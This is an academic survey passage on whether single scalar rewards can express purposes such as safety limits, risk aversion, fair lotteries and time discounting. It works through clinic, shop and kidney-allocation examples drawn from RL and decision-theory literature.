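A penalty of 20,000 works in the first clinic, where skipping the check gains 10 but carries an expected penalty of 20. In the second clinic the expected penalty is only 0.2, so the surgeon skips the check. A penalty of 2,000,000 would work in both, but not in a third clinic with a small enough risk. For any penalty M, if skipping the check adds a risk of 5/M, the expected penalty is 5, which is less than the 10 gained. An infinite penalty doesn't help either, because every policy with any risk would then total minus infinity,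 and a 1% risk would rank the same as a 50% one.

This could also be a reason to doubt the preference. Under a strict priority, speed matters only when two options carry exactly the same risk, which hardly ever happens with realistic estimates. The surgeon in the second clinic would spend ten hours on a check to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000. Many people who say safety comes first would probably not go that far, and a finite penalty may describe their preferences better. Shakerinava and colleagues limit lexicographic objectives to aims that nobody would trade off, and say these may be less common in practice.

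### Limits on expected totals

A surgeon might instead accept any risk below some limit and then work as fast as possible. A constrained MDP models this kind of purpose. It has several reward functions, r₀ to rₙ, and the agent looks for the policy π that

maximises V₀(π), subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for every i from 1 to n

where Vᵢ(π) is the expected discounted total of reward rᵢ and θᵢ is the lowest acceptable value.

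Bowling and colleagues show that such a purpose can violate independence. In their example, an agent chooses L or R twice. The goal is to earn as much of a base reward as possible without letting the expected total of a second reward fall below zero. Suppose the history LL earns 4 on the base reward and −1 on the second, RL earns 1 and 0, and RR earns 0 and 1.

| Lottery | Base reward | Second reward | Within the limit? |
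|---|---|---|---|
| A: RL or RR, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| B: LL | 4 | −1 | No |
| A or RR, equally likely | 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |
| B or RR, equally likely | 2 | 0 | Yes |

The agent prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. When each is mixed evenly with RR, both mixtures are within the limit and the one with B earns more, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained MDPs don't always fit their notion of a goal. They keep the reward hypothesis unchanged and treat these purposes as outside its scope.

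Csaba Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example of how strange the resulting behaviour can be. Adapted to a clinic, the example has a base reward and a safety reward, and the expected total of the safety reward must not be negative. A case is complicated with probability 0.8 and simple otherwise. A simple case earns 1 on both rewards. In a complicated case, waiting earns 0 on both, while aggressive treatment earns 1 on the base reward and −1 on the safety reward. If the doctor treats complicated cases aggressively with probability m, the expected safety reward is 0.2 − 0.8m, so m can be at most ¼. If only two thirds of cases were complicated, m could be as high as ½, so how often the doctor may treat a complicated case aggressively depends on how common such cases are.

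The best policy therefore chooses at random whether to treat, and the right probability of treating depends on how likely a simple case was, even though the doctor already knows that this case is complicated. Adding the safety reward to the base reward with a weight λ doesn't reproduce this policy. The treatment is then worth 1 − λ, so the doctor should always treat if λ is below 1 and never treat if it is above. At λ = 1 every policy ties, so the combined reward doesn't favor treating with probability ¼. A learning program can still find the best policy by adjusting λ, raising it when the policy breaks the limit and lowering it otherwise. In Szepesvári's simulation, this worked only when the program changed the policy much more slowly than λ.

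Organisations may also find it hard to defend decisions made by coin toss. But Szepesvári shows that without random choice, even checking whether any policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) places constrained MDPs in a larger class of goals that no fixed Markov reward can express.

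Szepesvári thinks constrained MDPs contradict the reward hypothesis if the hypothesis means that a single reward function is enough for any problem. He prefers to read the hypothesis as advice to work on problems with one objective, because researchers will make the fastest progress that way.

Whether it is right to limit an average again depends on who bears the results. Such a limit may suit a clinic's costs, but a patient who gets the aggressive treatment gains nothing from the fact that a simple case might have come in instead.

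### Several rewards, each with a minimum

Limits can also replace maximisation. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, asks when a designer can choose several rewards, and a minimum total for each, so that the acceptable policies are exactly those that meet every minimum.

This method can express the requirement that the two wards use the same protocol, which a single Markov reward could not. Suppose the doctor receives 1 for each day of protocol 2 in ward A or protocol 1 in ward B, and 0 otherwise. With the alternating rota and γ = 0.9, policy 11 totals 4.74 and policy 22 totals 5.26, while the mixed policies 12 and 21 total 0 and 10, so requiring a total between 4 and 6 allows only the matching policies. The upper limit is equivalent to a minimum of −6 on the total of a second reward, the negative of the first.

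Miura proves that this is possible for any set of policies that don't choose at random, unless an acceptable policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as an unacceptable one does. That exception covers the doctor who never leaves ward A. The designer needs at most one reward per unacceptable policy, because each reward and its minimum can exclude one.

The guarantee doesn't cover random choices. A doctor who tosses a coin between the protocols every morning also totals 5 on average and meets both minimums, even though the wards then get the same protocol only by chance. Changing the minimums wouldn't help. On average, this doctor uses each protocol in each ward as often as one who tosses a coin once and then follows 11 or 22 for good, so their expected totals are the same.

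Miura notes that a set of acceptable policies can violate the independence axiom, and proposes studying how this relates to designers' limited rationality, without deciding whether the designer or the reward is at fault. Bowling and colleagues agree that several reward functions can express more than a single one can, but point out that this requires giving up at least one axiom.

### Drives with limits

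Hamidi and Deacon argue that living things have purposes of this kind. A bacterium has to keep its temperature, acidity and water content within limits. They describe each drive as a minimal criterion, which is a condition to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise. They accept that a single reward can combine many drives, but object to treating a limit as one more term in a sum.

Hamidi and Deacon's example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget". Suppose each trip brings one meal and a 10% risk of death, and the budget is 5%. The animal does best to go out half the time, at random. As with the doctor's weighted coin, no fixed penalty for death makes this the only best policy. They see this as an argument against scalar reward as a model of living agents, though they don't dispute Bowling and colleagues' theorem. They also cite evidence that individual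 dopamine neurons track errors about different features of a reward. This suggests brains keep several signals separate, but an animal still has to choose one action.

The step from lethal limits to a risk budget needs more support. A lethal limit applies to an animal's actual temperature, not its average. A mammal that spent half its time at a body temperature of 20°C and half at 54°C would die, even though its average would be a healthy 37°C. An ordinary reward function can represent this by treating death as a state after which every reward is zero. The independence axiom fails only if the animal caps its expected risk, and it isn't obvious why natural selection would favour a cap over a trade-off. An animal already at its cap would turn down a month's food to avoid a tiny additional risk.

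## Expected values, risk and uneven quality

Suppose a steady clinic gives every patient a diagnosis of quality 0.7, while an erratic clinic gives 70% of its patients a perfect diagnosis, scored 1, and the other 30% none, scored 0. If the reward is the quality of the diagnosis, both clinics average 0.7 per patient, so a planner that maximises expected reward is indifferent between them, though many patients would prefer one to the other.

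### Changing the scale

The tie depends on how the designer scores a partial diagnosis. Suppose a score of 0.7 means the doctor found seven of the patient's ten problems, and doctors usually find the most serious ones first. The first few problems should then count for more than the last few. Taking the square root of each patient's score has this effect. The steady clinic now averages √0.7, or about 0.84, while the erratic clinic still averages 0.70 because its scores are all 0 or 1, which don't change when you take the square root.

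Squaring the scores instead would give 0.49 against 0.70, which suits purposes where partial success is nearly useless. Ávila Pires and colleagues, in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, give the example of searching for new algorithms. Researchers can throw away poor results, so a program that occasionally finds an exceptional algorithm may be worth more than one that always finds fairly good ones.

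The number 0.7 could also come from a question about gambles, as in Haddawy and Hanks's method. It would then mean that the patient finds this diagnosis exactly as good as a 70% chance of a perfect one and a 30% chance of none. The erratic clinic offers that gamble, so a patient who still preferred the steady clinic would contradict the earlier answer. On this scale the number already includes the patient's attitude to risk. The loss in the two-clinics case therefore comes from using a count instead of a utility, and the designer can fix it by changing the reward for closing a case.

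### A penalty on spread

Rescaling doesn't help when the purpose is to keep a total predictable. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 for itself. Suppose these are dozens of enquiries at the shop in two successive weeks, and a fair coin decides the first week. The owner wants plenty of enquiries but also wants to know how many staff to hire, so the owner scores a policy by

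E[G] − λ Var(G)

where G is the total for the two weeks, Var(G) is its variance (the average squared distance from its mean), and λ is how much the owner minds unpredictability.

| Rule for the second week | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 − 0.25λ |
| Always take 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 − 0.25λ |
| Offset the first week | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
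| Repeat the first week | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 − λ |

Offsetting beats always taking 1 when 1 > 1.5 − 0.25λ, that is, when λ > 2. The owner should then turn away the second dozen after a good week and accept it after a bad one. Choosing at random in the second week never beats the best of these four rules.

If the state records only that it is the second week, no reward function can produce this behaviour. However the designer rewards taking 0 and taking 1, either the same choice is best whatever happened in the first week, or the two choices tie. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to temporal γ-indifference and say that enlarging the state overcomes it. Once the state includes the first week's result, the designer can give a reward of 1 for offsetting that result and 0 for anything else.

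That reward identifies the best action only for this coin toss. Suppose the first week were certain to bring a dozen enquiries. Taking another dozen would then give a total of 2 with no variance, so the score would be 2 and the owner should accept them. The repaired reward would still be higher for turning them away. Replacing the reward with a utility for each total has the same problem. Offsetting is the best choice under the coin toss only if a total of 1 has a higher utility than a total of 2, yet the owner prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1.

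No utility function over outcomes can reproduce these preferences, because the variance penalty violates independence. With λ = 3 and totals counted in dozens of enquiries, a certain total of 0 scores 0, while an even chance of 0 or 1 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. The owner would therefore refuse a free even chance of a dozen enquiries, despite preferring a dozen to none. A smaller λ only raises the stakes at which this happens, because an even chance of k dozen or none scores k/2 − λk²/4, which is negative once k is above 2/λ. This is a good reason to doubt that variance measures what the owner minds, since it penalises a surprisingly good week as heavily as a surprisingly bad one.

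### When the running total is enough

Suppose the owner has staff for exactly one dozen enquiries and wants the total, G, to be as close to 1 as possible. Each history then has the utility −(G − 1)², whatever else might have happened. The agent needs to remember only the running total, and each week's reward can be the change in utility, as it was for the tomato deliveries. Variance has a similar formula but measures distance from the policy's own mean, so the target changes whenever the policy does.

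A planner can still find the best policy by trying different targets. For any policy, the average squared distance from a fixed number m is smallest when m is the mean. The owner's score is therefore the highest value, over all m, of

E[G − λ(G − m)²]

For a fixed m, this is an ordinary expected utility. The planner can solve the problem for each m and keep the best answer. With λ = 3, the best answer uses m = 1 for the coin toss and m = 2 for the certain dozen. So the running total is enough memory for the agent to act well, even though no single reward represents the owner's purpose in every market.

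A more common measure of risk is conditional value-at-risk, the average result in the worst fraction τ of cases. For the half of each clinic's patients with the worst results, the average is 0.7 at the steady clinic and 0.4 at the erratic one, where 30 of every 50 such patients get nothing and 20 get a perfect diagnosis.

This measure violates independence too. Ávila Pires and colleagues compare a certain 0 with an even chance of −1 or 2. With τ = ½ the worst halves average 0 and −1, so the certain 0 wins. Mixing each option evenly with a certain 2 changes these averages to 0 and 0.5, and the preference reverses. As with variance, though, one can search for the right target. Ávila Pires and colleagues build on a 2011 result by Bäuerle and Ott, in which the planner looks for the policy and threshold k with the highest value of

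k + (1/τ) E[min(G − k, 0)]

For the erratic clinic, with τ = ½, the best threshold is 1, which gives 1 + 2 × (−0.3) = 0.4, as before.

### Planning with whole distributions

With a discount, the agent has to know how much future rewards will count as well as what it has earned so far. Bäuerle and Ott's solution, which Ávila Pires and colleagues extend to many other objectives, is to add one number to the state, called the stock. The user chooses its starting value c₀, and after each reward r the stock changes from c to

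c′ = (c + r)/γ

For example, an agent that should collect a discounted total of 3 starts with a stock of −3. If it earns 1 in the first week and γ is 0.9, its stock becomes −2/0.9, or about −2.22. It still needs 2 toward the original total, but each unit of reward next week adds only 0.9 to that total, so it would have to earn about 2.22 then.

The planning method also keeps the probability distribution of total discounted future reward for each state and stock, whereas Bellman's method keeps only the average. To evaluate an action, the planning method adds the stock to each possible total, applies a utility function f to each sum and averages the results.

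Ávila Pires and colleagues then ask when the extra machinery is unnecessary, because an ordinary discounted reward on the enlarged state would do the same job. They prove that it would if, for some α between 0 and 1,

f(γx) = αf(x) + (1 − α)f(0) for every x

The new discount factor is α, which must be below 1 if γ is. The reward for a step is then αf(c′) − f(c) + (1 − α)f(0). On an endless discounted task, the slope of f must also be bounded. On a task of limited length, the average size of the new rewards must be bounded instead.

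The equation requires that multiplying every total by γ, as a week's delay does, leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged. The utility −|x|, which measures closeness to a target, satisfies it with α = γ. The reward then simplifies to |c| − |c + r|, the amount by which the agent has moved closer to its target. If each apple adds 1 to the stock and there is no discount, an agent that starts with a stock of −3 gets a reward of 1 for each of the first three apples and −1 for the fourth. Keramati and Gutkin had designed the same kind of reward in 2011 to model animals that keep their internal state near a set point.

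The utility min(x, 0) also satisfies the equation, so a starting stock of −100 can represent the goal of delivering 100 tons of tomatoes. The utility −e^(−x), a standard model of risk aversion, does not satisfy it when γ is below 1. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that recording the discounted total and the current value of γᵗ separately would remove this restriction.

They also prove that if an objective isn't an expected utility, no reward on the enlarged state can reproduce it. Planning with distributions can handle a few such objectives, at least for tasks of limited length. One example is to accept only policies that are certain to finish with a total of zero or more. A policy with a 1% chance of falling short then ranks no higher than one with a 99% chance, which no expected utility allows. Mixing two policies with a third can turn a preference between them into a tie but can't reverse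 it, so this objective meets the weaker form of independence that Colaço Carr and colleagues used. Under conditional value-at-risk, mixing can reverse a preference, which is why the planner needs the search over thresholds.

The researchers tested the idea by training a neural network called DηN and setting different target totals by changing only the starting stock. One test used a four-by-four grid with a reward of 2 in one corner and −1 in another. The other used the video game Pong, where a player gains a point for scoring and loses one when the opponent scores. They trained 30 agents for the grid and 12 for Pong, with γ = 0.997.

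| Task | Requested total | Average total | Average distance from request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 7 | 6.95 | 0.05 |
| Grid | 3 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Grid | −2 | −1.85 | 0.15 |
| Pong | 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| Pong | −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |
| Pong | 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |

The last column matters because an average could be near the target even if individual results missed widely in both directions. The agents did what the researchers asked, including losing by a set amount, except when asked for 4 in Pong. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few examples of totals near 4. They also had to copy each Pong experience with different stocks, much as the learning method for reward machines reuses each email. And they cut the games from thirty minutes to 25 seconds, because a point scored after 25 seconds counts for only 0.32 of its original value. The results are good evidence that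 one agent can follow many different targets, but only over short periods.

### One kidney, two patients

Patients at the erratic clinic may at least have equal chances beforehand, and many people value equal chances for their own sake. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, consider a hospital with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and would benefit equally. Many people think the hospital should draw lots instead of giving the kidney to Ann.

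The economist Peter Diamond used a case like this in 1967 to object to Harsanyi's argument for adding up people's utilities. If the kidney is worth 10 whoever gets it, a fair draw is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10, the same as giving it to Ann. Independence requires this tie, because swapping Ann for Bob in half the cases replaces one outcome with an equally good one.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) points out that maximizing expected reward can permit random choice but never requires it. If the kidney would help Ann even slightly more, the tie disappears and she gets it every time. According to *Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026), standard cost-effectiveness analysis in healthcare has this consequence because it gives fair chances no value of their own.

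People also draw lots for other reasons. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said that the crew should have chosen the victims by lot, partly to guard against partiality. An ordinary reward can reflect that reason by penalising favouritism, but Diamond's objection concerns only the value of the equal chance itself.

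To represent that value, Epstein and Segal replace independence with weaker conditions and derive a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. A simple example is the product of Ann's expected utility and Bob's. If the kidney is worth 1, giving it to Ann scores 1 × 0 = 0, a fair draw scores ½ × ½ = ¼, and a draw that gives Ann a one-third chance scores 2/9. The fair draw scores higher than any other choice. The variance penalty also violates independence, but in the opposite direction, since it can make a gamble between two equally good lotteries worse than either. With λ = 2, a certain total of 1 and an even chance of 1 or 2 both score 1, but tossing a coin between them scores only 0.875.

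Bradley and Stefánsson show that the patients' own dislike of risk counts against the draw. In one theory of risk aversion, a chance p of getting the kidney is worth p² times the kidney's value, so an even chance is worth only a quarter of that value to each patient. The draw is therefore worth half the kidney's value to the two patients combined, whereas giving the kidney outright to either one is worth all of it. If the hospital respects the patients' own valuations and they share the same attitude to risk, it will favour the draw only if it dislikes inequality more than they dislike risk. With $100 in place of the kidney, suppose Ann and Bob each find an even chance of the money as good as $45. If a planner thinks giving all the money to one of them is only as good as giving each of them $40, the planner will favour the draw.

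GX-Chen and colleagues found a use for random choice unrelated to fairness. Suppose a request to a language model has two equally likely meanings, each with a different correct answer. Their objective scores the better of two independently drawn answers. If the model gives the first answer with probability p, the expected score is ½ + p − p², which is highest at p = ½, where it is 0.75. Always giving the same answer scores 0.5. A model that could choose its two answers together would give one of each and score 1, so random choice is only a substitute for coordination here, whereas for Ann and Bob the equal chance is itself the goal.

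### Tossing again

Suppose the hospital tosses a coin and Ann wins. If it then considers the choice afresh, it still has one kidney and two equally needy patients, so it should toss again, and so on for ever. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, connect this kind of problem to older debates about risk aversion. The shop owner has a similar problem. After a good first week nothing uncertain remains, so a fresh calculation favours taking the second dozen, contrary to the original plan.

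Epstein and Segal answer that the hospital should take into account the chance Bob has already had. Judged before the first toss, accepting the result gives each patient a chance of ½ and scores ¼. Tossing again whenever Ann wins would give Ann a chance of ¼ and Bob ¾, which scores only 3/16. A hospital that still counts the branch where Bob won will therefore accept the first result.

Harsanyi also objected that nature has already distributed health and talent by chance, and asked why "a bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than "the great biological lottery". Epstein and Segal reply that their theory treats the two alike, and that another toss may be unnecessary if nature has already given people equal chances. But the theory doesn't determine when to start counting chances. If the count starts before birth, the hospital might regard Ann's and Bob's illnesses as part of a draw that has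 already taken place.

### Making the draw part of the outcome

Defenders of expected utility, including the philosopher John Broome, reply that Diamond described the outcomes in too little detail. Receiving a kidney after a fair draw is a different outcome from receiving it by decree. If the first is worth 11 and the second 10, the draw is worth 11, and preferring it doesn't violate independence. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, notes that alleged counterexamples of this kind usually assume that utility depends only on material goods. Another such example involves a mother who has one treat for her children and wants to be fair.

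An MDP can encode this advice if drawing lots is an action and the state records the result. Giving the kidney to the winner earns a reward of 11, and giving it to anyone without a draw earns 10. With γ = 0.99, one draw followed by the transplant has a discounted return of 10.89, which is higher than the return from giving the kidney immediately without a draw or from drawing a second time.

However, the draw must be an event in the history. If the agent chooses at random inside its own program, the history records only that Ann got the kidney, as it would if the agent always favoured Ann. A reward function on histories must therefore give both cases the same value. The hospital would have to toss a coin and record the toss, which fairness to Bob probably requires anyway.

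The record must also include the odds, because a draw that gives Ann a 90% chance is less fair than an even one. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that outcomes need careful description, but they question whether any description can favour the draw without causing contradictions. For example, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires a ranking of every lottery, including one in which Ann is certain to get the kidney through an even draw. A draw she is certain to win isn't even, so no policy could produce this lottery and nobody could sensibly say how good it would be.

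*Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism* (Stefánsson, 2015) instead lets the value of what happened depend on what could have happened. Similarly, Bradley and Stefánsson assign a value to each outcome together with the lottery that produced it. Valuing outcomes this way can favour the fair draw whether or not the patients dislike risk, but Bradley and Stefánsson accept that their theory may be too permissive without further constraints. If the value of a kidney can depend in any way on the odds of getting it, the theory can fit almost any preference between lotteries.

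## Discounting a purpose that is never completed

A shop owner can use a mailing list in two ways. Sending every offer to everyone brings in 10 dozen enquiries this month, but most people then unsubscribe, and the rest bring in 1 dozen a month from then on. Sending only an occasional newsletter brings in 2 dozen a month for ever. The discounted totals are

Exhausting the list: 10 + γ + γ² + … = 10 + γ/(1 − γ)

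Tending the list: 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2/(1 − γ)

Exhausting the list gains 8 now and loses 1 in every later month, so it is the better plan when γ/(1 − γ) is less than 8, or equivalently when γ is below 8/9.

| γ | Exhausting | Tending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 | 10 |
| 8/9 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 109 | 200 |

The enquiries and the marketing purpose are the same in every row. But an auditor using Tschantz, Datta and Wing's method with γ = 0.8 would conclude that an employee who tended the list wasn't acting for marketing, and with γ = 0.95 would conclude the same about an employee who exhausted it. The auditor needs a reason for choosing one γ over the other, and that reason depends on what γ stands for.

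### What γ stands for

The discount factor γ may represent impatience. Setting γ = 0.9 then means that the owner values nine enquiries this month as much as ten next month, and only the owner can say whether that is true.

The discount factor γ may instead stand for the chance that the process continues, as Murphy interprets it. If the shop survives each month with probability γ and otherwise closes for good, it is still open t months from now with probability γᵗ, so a reward r due then has an expected value of γᵗr. Adding these up gives the usual discounted sum, even though the owner cares about every month equally. Here γ is an empirical quantity that the owner could estimate from how often similar shops close.

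The two reasons for discounting can combine. If the owner's impatience and the risk of closing each justify a discount factor of 0.94, either alone favours tending the list, but together they give 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.88, which favours exhausting it.

A modeller may also choose γ only to keep the total finite. Any value below 1 does that, so this is no reason to choose 0.8 over 0.95. The modeller should check whether the best plan depends on the choice. Here, tending the list is the best plan for every γ between 8/9 and 1.

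Finally, γ may be a setting that makes learning easier. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, notes that several researchers have treated discounting as a tool for optimisation or for regularisation (keeping a program from relying too heavily on uncertain estimates). If a program's estimate of the monthly enquiries from a tended list is wrong by 0.1, its estimate of the list's value is wrong by 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 0.5 when γ is 0.8 but 10 when γ is 0.99. A lower γ therefore makes the estimates steadier, but it can change the task. If an owner whose γ is 0.95 trains a program with 0.8, the program will exhaust the list, a loss of 11 by the owner's measure.

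### The effective horizon

Let H, the effective horizon, be the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …. Multiplying H by γ gives the same sum without its first term, so γH = H − 1, and H = 1/(1 − γ). A steady reward is worth as much as if the owner counted H months in full and ignored the rest. The horizon is 5 months when γ is 0.8, 20 when it is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99. If γ is a survival probability, H is also the number of months the owner should expect the shop to last, including this one. Tending the list pays off if the horizon is longer than nine months.

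Months beyond the horizon still count, because the months after the first n carry a share γⁿ of the total weight. With γ = 0.95, 36% of the weight lies beyond the 20-month horizon but less than 5% lies beyond five years, so nearly all the value of an endless purpose comes from its first five years.

When γ is close to 1, a small change in it has a large effect on value. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 adds over 10% to the value of a steady income. The horizon grows from 100 steps to 111. Few people could say which of the two values of γ describes their preferences.

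Uncertainty about the risk of closing causes a further problem. Suppose the owner thinks the shop's monthly chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.95. Planning with the average, 0.875, favours exhausting the list, by 17 to 16. But averaging the values in the table gives 21.5 for exhausting and 25 for tending. The average γ gives the wrong answer because the list is worth so much more if the shop is safe.

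### Part of the purpose or a distortion

One can treat γ as part of what the purpose means. Abel and Ho argue that a list of rewards has no meaning until someone decides how to combine them over time, and Bowling and colleagues' theorem derives the discounts from the same preferences as the rewards. "Marketing" would then be an incomplete description of a purpose, like "a good diagnosis" that doesn't specify how much speed matters. An owner who must pay the rent this month and an owner building up a family business have different purposes, even if both count enquiries.

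One objection is that marketing is about winning customers, and nothing in that purpose makes customers won now more valuable than customers won in ten years. With a monthly γ of 0.95, an enquiry in ten years counts for about 0.002 of one now, so the shop should give up 470 of those later enquiries to gain one today. A company that set up a marketing department with no planned end probably never intended that trade, which the modeller introduced by choosing γ.

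Both positions can be right, because they suit different reasons for discounting. Real impatience is part of the purpose. The risk of closing belongs in the transition probabilities, as a small chance each month of moving to a closed state where every reward is zero, and the purpose itself then needs no discount. A γ chosen for finite sums or easier learning distorts the purpose whenever it changes which plan is best. Tschantz, Datta and Wing give two reasons for discounting, impatience and finite sums. Only impatience gives an auditor grounds for accusing the employee who tended the list.

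### Why the discount might be constant

*Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) derived impatience from simpler conditions on how someone ranks endless streams of consumption. The ranking must be continuous, and changes in the first period must be able to affect it. Preferences about one period must not depend on what happens in others. There must be a best stream and a worst stream. The last condition is stationarity, which means that removing a first item shared by two streams doesn't change which one ranks higher. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* gives the example that someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one in 30 days to two in 31.

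Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, fix some technical faults in Koopmans's work. They prove that a ranking that meets their version of the conditions has a utility function for each period and a constant discount factor between 0 and 1.

If a best stream exists, the discount factor γ must be below 1. Suppose replacing an ordinary month with a good one adds 1 to a stream's value if the change happens now. Doing this for n months, starting now, adds 1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹. If γ were 1 or more, this sum would grow without limit as n increased, and the stream's value would eventually exceed that of the best stream.

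Instead of requiring a best stream, Bleichrodt and colleagues assume that if a stream is better than some constant level, it stays better when that level replaces everything after a sufficiently distant date. This comes close to assuming that the far future hardly matters, which a defender of equal weights denies. An owner who judged plans by their long-run average would reject the assumption. Two dozen enquiries a month for ever averages two dozen, but two dozen a month for a thousand years and one dozen afterwards averages only one dozen, which is no better than one dozen throughout.

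The condition about the first period is more appealing in its own right. The HET Website explains that it stops an endless series of tiny gains from outweighing any present loss, however terrible. Without a discount, the owner should give up a thousand dozen enquiries now for an extra hundredth of a dozen every month for ever. With γ = 0.95, those future gains are worth only 0.19 of a dozen.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gave a different argument, about whether people keep to their plans. Suppose the owner gives this month a weight of 1, next month 0.45, and each later month 0.9 times the weight of the month before. The mailing list will arrive next month. Today, exhausting it is worth 0.45 × 19 = 8.55 and tending it 0.45 × 20 = 9, so the owner plans to tend it. When the list arrives, that month has a weight of 1. Exhausting is now worth 10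 + 4.5 = 14.5 and tending 2 + 9 = 11, so the owner abandons the plan, although nothing unexpected has happened.

Strotz proved that if the weight depends only on the delay, people will always keep to their earlier plans only if the weight for a delay of t has the form kᵗ. With such weights, someone who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 will choose the same division in 1957. People with other weights can bind themselves in advance, as the owner could by buying software that limits the number of emails, or they can choose a plan that allows for their own future disobedience.

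This is a good argument for a constant discount over a changing one, but it gives no reason to discount in the first place, because k = 1 also keeps plans consistent. It also applies only to weights based on delay. Strotz contrasts these with weights based on the calendar, such as caring more about champagne on one's birthday, a preference that doesn't change as the date approaches. *Time consistency and stationarity*, a post on a philosophy blog, likewise separates the two conditions, since a rational person's preferences might fail to be stationary without leading to broken plans. Another example is the owner who is unsure how risky the shop is. After ten months in business, the shop's estimated chance of surviving another month rises from 0.875 to about 0.93, but a plan made at the start could already have allowed for that.

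People's choices often violate stationarity, but a model with constant discounting might still be close enough. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, study choices between single rewards at different dates. They show that preferences that almost satisfy stationarity have a utility function close to one with constant discounting, and they relate the gap to the size of the violation. One of their results shows that if discount factors are strictly decreasing, approximate stationarity implies exactly constant discounting.

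A small error in the utility function can change which action the model recommends. If the owner's γ is 0.9 and the model uses 0.88, the model will recommend exhausting the list when tending is better. The owner loses only 1 out of 20, though, and Chambers and Echenique argue that the best choice under the approximate model is nearly the best under the true one. Their results on timing concern single rewards, so they don't directly cover endless streams.

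*Schedules and Prioritization* (Chen and Urgun, 2026) derives a constant discount for a different measure of time. Each project has its own clock, which advances only when someone works on it. The mailing list would then lose no value while the owner was busy with something else.

### Ramsey's objection

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. Ramsey assumed that later enjoyments count as much as earlier ones, and called discounting them "ethically indefensible" and a result of weak imagination. Later in the paper Ramsey tried a discount, but insisted that the rate be constant, for much the same reason as Strotz. If people in 1928 used a higher rate for the first fifty years only, they would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, while people in 2000 following the same rule would compare them at the higher one.

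An undiscounted total can be infinite, so Ramsey instead minimised the sum of each year's shortfall from the highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called Bliss. The same method works for the mailing list if 2 dozen a month is the most the owner can sustain. Tending the list then has no shortfall, while exhausting it gains 8 at first and falls short by 1 every month afterwards, so exhausting it is behind for good after nine months.

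The method doesn't always work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) gives David Gale's example of a cake that never spoils or grows. Suppose eating an amount x gives √x units of enjoyment. Dividing one cake evenly over n days gives a total enjoyment of n × √(1/n) = √n, so spreading it over more days is always better. But spreading it over infinitely many days leaves nothing to eat on any of them, so there is no best plan without discounting. With γ = 0.9, the best plan is to eat 19% of the remaining cake each day.

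Peter Diamond also showed that treating generations equally conflicts with two mild conditions. According to the encyclopedia, any numerical measure of endless streams that is continuous and rises whenever one generation gains and none loses must discount some generations. A paper in the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* reports a similar difficulty. It starts from the premise that a gain is equally welcome in any future decade, then finds that no utility function over all consumption paths can satisfy this and the other usual conditions.

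Low discount rates can also demand large sacrifices. In a simple economy where capital earns 5% a year, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates the best share of output to save, using assumptions from three economists' work on climate change:

| Source of the assumptions | Yearly discount rate | How fast extra consumption loses value (σ) | Share to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 3% | 1 | 40% |
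| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 98% |
| Cline | 0% | 1.5 | 67% |

It is absurd for a country, especially a poor one, to save 98% of its output. But Cline's assumptions lead to a lower share than Stern's without any discounting, because Cline assumes that extra consumption is worth much less to people who are already rich, as later generations would be. The absurd result may therefore be partly a reason to change the reward function rather than to discount.

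Ramsey objected to discounting the future out of impatience. His objection doesn't rule out weighting the future by the chance that anyone will be there, which he set aside by assuming that no disaster would occur. It also concerns people's well-being, so it is weaker for a shop than for a hospital. A shop wrongs nobody by discounting future enquiries, but a hospital with a monthly γ of 0.95 would let about 470 patients go untreated in ten years' time in order to treat one now.

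Ramsey may have seen personal choices differently too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) mentions an earlier talk in which Ramsey seemed content to discount. The economist Ken-Ichi Akao suggests that Ramsey was describing a personal discount rate in the talk and a public one in the paper.

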